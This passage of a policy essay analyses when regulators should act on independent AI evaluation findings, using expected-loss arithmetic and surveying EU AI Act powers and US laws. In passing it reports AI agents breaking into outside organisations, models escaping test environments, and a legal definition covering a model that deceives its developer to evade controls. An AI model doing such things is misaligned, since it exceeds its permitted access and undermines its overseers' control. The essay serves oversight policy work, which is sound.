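The scheme reduces this danger by grading results, so a small team needs no licence or accreditation. Anyone can make a report and publish it, unlike under Louisiana's restriction on community air data. Raising a report to a documented result mostly takes careful record-keeping. The South African sentiment study had no outside funding and used volunteers, university computers and some rented computing. *PREP-Eval* is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*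 (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance on automatically graded tests, which the network expects to be among the first that new evaluators run.

Reproduction and confirmation are the expensive steps, and the person who raised the concern shouldn't have to pay for them. A doctor who notices a strange side effect doesn't have to fund the clinical trial. The regulator or a common industry fund could pay, and the developer could provide access to the model.

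Somebody still has to choose which reports deserve a second test, and the scheme can't solve that problem by itself. Officials may pick the ones in English, from people they know, about harms they already worry about. A regulator could set aside part of its testing budget for reports drawn at random from those that meet the entry conditions. If it has 200 reports and money for 20 tests, it might choose 15 by seriousness and draw the other five by lot from the remaining 185. Each of those 185 would have only about a 3% chance of selection, but after a few years the regulator would know how often it had been passing over correct reports. It should also let people who speak the language concerned check the scoring, since an automated judge that misreads Kiswahili could reject a correct report from Nairobi.

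## When an independent result should trigger action

### How companies and governments respond now

When outside evaluators find a serious risk, companies seldom document a response. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) counts 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports came from academics, evaluation organisations and government institutes, so some findings are official results.

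The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse evidence about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company.

A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and had explicitly credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would not have met this standard. IBM and Microsoft probably would have met it in 2018, because they referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

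The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored. If half of the 154 findings led to unannounced fixes, the share without a response would fall to 43%. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, also relied on public documents and probably underestimated what companies do. It adds that a company may acknowledge a risk without addressing it effectively, so public documents can also overstate what companies do.

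Governments did little more. The Belfer researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. Private responses are less likely to affect this count, because binding government action usually leaves a public record. But for most of the period, few governments had the power to act, and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, the study's last month.

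### A rule for acting

A regulator can't restrict every system that somebody calls dangerous. If it does nothing, the expected loss is the probability of danger, p, multiplied by the loss that action would have avoided, L. If it acts, it pays the cost of acting, C, whether or not the system is dangerous. It should therefore act when:

**p × L > C**

Suppose 10% of systems of some kind are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 such systems after two tests whose errors are unrelated.

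| Systems | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by the first test | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Flagged by both tests | 64 | 36 | 64% |

Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds are 1 to 9 at the start, 4 to 9 after one alarm and 16 to 9 after two.

Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100. Demanding information would cause a loss of 1, an official retest 5, and restricting the system 40, mostly in lost benefits to its users. After one alarm, the expected loss from the system is 31, which is more than the loss from the demand or the retest but less than the loss from the restriction. After two alarms it is 64, which is enough to justify the restriction.

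This comparison is too generous to testing, though. Even with no alarm, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the 5 that a test costs, so the rule seems to favour an official test of every system. But a test avoids harm only if its result changes what the regulator does. The value of a retest after one alarm is easier to see by following both possible results, assuming that the retest is as accurate as the first test:

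- There is a 38% chance that the retest flags the system again. The regulator then restricts it, at a cost of 40.
- There is a 62% chance that the retest clears it. The probability of danger falls back to 10%, and the regulator accepts an expected loss of 10.

With the retest, the average loss is 0.385 × 40 + 0.615 × 10 + 5 ≈ 26.5, about 4 less than the 30.8 for doing nothing.

Without an earlier alarm, a single official test could not justify a restriction, because even a positive result would leave the probability at 31%. A positive result would make a retest worthwhile, but the first test would produce one in only 26% of cases. The option to retest is therefore worth about 1 on average (0.26 × 4), much less than the 5 that the first test costs. An outsider's alarm costs the regulator almost nothing and helps it choose which systems to test.

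These steps roughly match the four evidence tiers, under which a documented result can justify a confirmatory test and a reproduced result can justify a temporary restriction. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to gather evidence faster.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers. If only 5% of systems were dangerous, one alarm would raise the probability that a system was dangerous to 17%. The same retest would then cost about 3 more than it saved, so the regulator would need a cheaper or more accurate test. Random checks could help the regulator estimate what share of systems are dangerous, but companies' own policies may be little help in deciding how much danger is too much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading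 developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and don't make clear who decides.

When the harm is already visible, as with Grok's images on X, p is close to 1 and a regulator can act at once, without a test.

### When a second alarm adds little

The 64% figure holds only if the two tests make unrelated errors. If both evaluators use the same faulty questions or the same scaffold, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. *Evaluation Cards* found that second measurements are rare, so a regulator will often have to commission one and can choose how much it differs from the first.

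Suppose the second test has a probability s of automatically giving the same result as the first, and that otherwise its errors are unrelated to the first test's. After a first alarm, the probability of a second is s + (1 − s) × 0.8 for a dangerous system and s + (1 − s) × 0.2 for a safe one.

| Chance that the second test copies the first | Probability of danger after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
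| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 35% |
| 100% | 31% |

At 50%, restriction only breaks even. A good second test should measure the same quantity but use new tasks, different software and different people.

### How much an official all-clear should count

Suppose one independent test indicates danger and an equally accurate government test does not. The government's result divides the odds of danger by 4, so the probability falls from 31% back to the original 10%. The government's result deserves more weight than the independent one only if its test makes fewer errors.

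If the official test caught 95% of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, an all-clear would cut the probability from 31% to about 2%. If weak elicitation meant the test caught only half of the dangerous systems, the probability would fall only to 19%. An all-clear for a different version or task may barely change the probability. For example, NIST's face recognition study could not have cleared Rekognition, which it didn't test.

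Some US government tests are secret, which makes their results hard to weigh. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks and "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to publish criteria for trusted-partner status, because none exist.

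*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of government records about the framework, but most of it remained unknown. Even if officials keep the test questions secret, they could publish how often their tests detect a dangerous ability in models already known to have it. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether an all-clear should lower their estimate of the chance that a model has the ability from 31% to 2% or only to 19%.

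### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, and stricter rules for those that carry systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office enforces both sets of rules with advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

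Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. That is a low standard of evidence, but the procedure is demanding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, to approve an alert. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to take measures or close it.

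Independent evaluators can't send a qualified alert themselves, but they can supply the evidence for one. Panel members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, and the panel can hold hearings with outside parties if at least three members ask. The European Commission's *Recital 163* explains that alerts are meant to trigger follow-ups such as investigations.

The AI Office can also demand documents and information without waiting for an alert, under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Developers that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

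If the information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access can be demanded. This can include access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, as well as every kind of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which would help keep the test questions secret.

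*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request safeguards when its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. An independent result alone can't meet that condition. The Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the copy of the article at ai-act-law.eu doesn't explicitly require an evaluation for these stronger measures. But all of the measures must be "necessary and appropriate", and a recall would be hard to defend with less evidence than a request for safeguards.

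In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act, meaning the evidence would be enough if nobody rebutted it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

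Independent evaluators can make only limited use of ordinary complaint channels. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model, not for academics who find a flaw in the model itself. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* takes complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It accepts supporting documents but requires complainants to identify themselves, while insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool.

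### How the EU has used its powers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this first use of the powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

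That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, which increased the pressure. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent information requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment.

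The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The publicly known steps against them are therefore demands for information, the least burdensome action in the example above. These demands were reportedly a response to the companies' inadequate disclosure after real incidents, so they don't show how the Office would treat an independent test result when no incident has occurred.

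### What US authorities can do

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents. The definition mainly covers events that have caused harm and leaves out most test results. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack plans that GAO obtained would probably not qualify, because they hurt nobody.

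Independent evidence might be more useful under another part of the same law, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an evaluator's result contradicted a company's published claim, the state's attorney general could investigate and seek up to $1 million per violation. The evidence would have to show that the company's statement was misleading, not that its model is dangerous.

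Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028 (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the provisions). Because these audits follow a schedule, an academic's report of a problem doesn't trigger one. The auditor could still examine the report, but if it came out just after an audit, the next one might be nearly a year away.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. Neither deadline depends on what an independent evaluator finds.

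| Law or commitment | Can an independent result start the process? | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the AI Office or a majority of the panel takes it up | A demand for information or an official evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | Sometimes, if it concerns a qualifying incident or exposes a misleading statement | An investigation and civil penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not through the audit, which is yearly | The next auditor may consider the result |
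| White House Accord | No | A company or its auditor may choose to respond |

A regulator that wanted a firmer link between independent results and action could copy EPA's methane programme, in which a qualified outsider's report requires the company to investigate. The Belfer researchers draw similar lessons from food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

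### False alarms and interested accusers

Most first alarms in the worked example are false: 180 of the 260 flagged systems are safe. A regulator that restricted all 260 would pay 10,400 to avoid losses of 8,000. If it asked each developer for information, retested each system and restricted only those flagged twice, the total would be:

260 × 1 + 260 × 5 + 100 × 40 = 5,560

This would avoid losses of 6,400, for a net gain of 840. False alarms are a good reason to avoid hasty restrictions, but the retests are still worth their cost. The policy still does harm, because it restricts 36 safe systems and misses 36 dangerous ones. Restrictions should therefore expire unless further evidence supports them.

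A harder problem is that the regulator may hear only about alarming results. Suppose five groups test the same system and only those with alarming results publish. If the system is safe, the chance that at least one group raises an alarm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it is dangerous, an alarm is almost certain. A regulator that learns only that somebody raised an alarm should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 14%, far less than 31%.

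Selective reporting is likely, because dramatic findings attract attention. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that such findings do well in the press and on social media, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for them. A competitor has an even clearer motive and could pay for many tests but publish only the worst result. The best defence is to ask for every test the evaluator ran, including those that found nothing. Multiple press releases about the same experiment should be counted as a single alarm.

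Critics may attack an evaluator's associations instead of its results. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and promoted work on AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Such ties are a reason to look for missing results or a biased choice of tests, but they can't show that a particular error rate is wrong.

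A restriction should rest on a test by a party that had no involvement in the original evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a role for such a party, paid for from a protected reserve. Similarly, the EU's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider whether the experts it appoints share ownership, management or staff with developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert but have no veto.

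### Developers that refuse access

A developer can make an independent test difficult and then dismiss its result because the evaluator had too little access. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a law school a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the product. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause. A US federal agency would have been in a stronger position, because procurement guidance tells agencies to make sure their contracts allow testing.

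Independent evaluators usually have no such bargaining power. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who tested its models. It recommended a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith research.

Developers have some valid criticisms of outside tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which may miss what an agent can do with good tools. But weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable, so it is a better reason to doubt a test that finds no dangerous ability than a test that finds one. A developer that disputes a finding of dangerous ability should say what the evaluator did wrong and provide the model version, settings and records needed to check.

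A developer's refusal to give access can itself be evidence of danger, though how much depends on the reason. If developers of dangerous systems refuse twice as often as developers of safe ones, a refusal doubles the odds that the system is dangerous. After one alarm, the probability would rise from 31% to 47%, enough to justify restriction in the worked example. If both groups refuse equally often because they fear leaks, the regulator learns nothing from a refusal. Offering a secure way to run the test would help separate the two cases, since a developer worried only about leaks would have less reason to refuse.

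Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Access also doesn't guarantee a useful result, a problem Brookings discusses in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

### Waiting for confirmation

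Retests take time, and a dangerous system may cause harm in the meantime. Suppose the loss of 100 would build up evenly over 50 weeks, or 2 a week. After one alarm, there is a 25% chance that the system is dangerous and the retest will detect it. Each week of delay therefore adds about 0.5 of expected loss that a prompt retest would have prevented, so a delay of eight or nine weeks would cancel the retest's net benefit of about 4.

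Regulators need deadlines, but a deadline can also help a developer avoid scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Whether a model was evaluated before release would then depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools.

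In the EU, the AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks, but Article 92 sets no deadline for any evaluation that follows.

The right action during a retest depends on whether the regulator can reverse the release. If a restriction causes a loss of 40 over 50 weeks, that is 0.8 a week. After one alarm, the expected loss from leaving the system available is about 0.6 a week (31% of 2), so a company could keep offering a hosted model while the test runs. But nobody can recall open weights, so releasing them now would give up the chance to act on the retest, and that chance is worth about 4. With these numbers, delaying the release would be worthwhile for up to about five weeks.

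### Standards of proof

A party in a civil lawsuit usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. Under the rule above, action is justified whenever p exceeds C / L, which is 40% for the restriction in the example. A 50% standard would match this rule only if C were half of L. It would be far too strict for a demand for information, where C is 1.

Courts don't normally ask regulators to prove a future harm the way an injured person proves a past one, but the evidence regulators need still depends on the standard written into the law. The EU requires only "reason to suspect" for an alert but "serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards, so more burdensome actions require stronger evidence.

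A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress set a stricter standard for blocking a model. Under the version Politico published in October 2026, the government could do so only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10,000, and 1% of similar models are dangerous. One alarm raises the probability to about 4%, so the expected loss is nearly 400, almost ten times the loss from a restriction. But a judge would probably not call a 4% risk imminent. Even if the probability were high, the government could lose in court because of timing. If a model would help a group build a weapon over two years, the catastrophe might be likely but not imminent until it was too late to recall the model.

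The bill's strict test does protect against a weakness in the rule. An official who imagines a large enough loss can justify blocking almost anything. A claimed loss of one million with a probability of one in 10,000 gives an expected loss of 100, more than twice the cost of restriction, even if both numbers are guesses. Requiring a judge's approval makes the government defend its numbers.

A law could keep that protection without requiring proof of imminence for every restriction. A regulator could order a hold of a few weeks based on a documented alarm, but would need a court's approval, supported by the retest, to extend it. The EU's urgent measures partly resemble this, but they require signs that the developer has broken the law. A company can follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model, so a short hold should require evidence of danger rather than of a violation.
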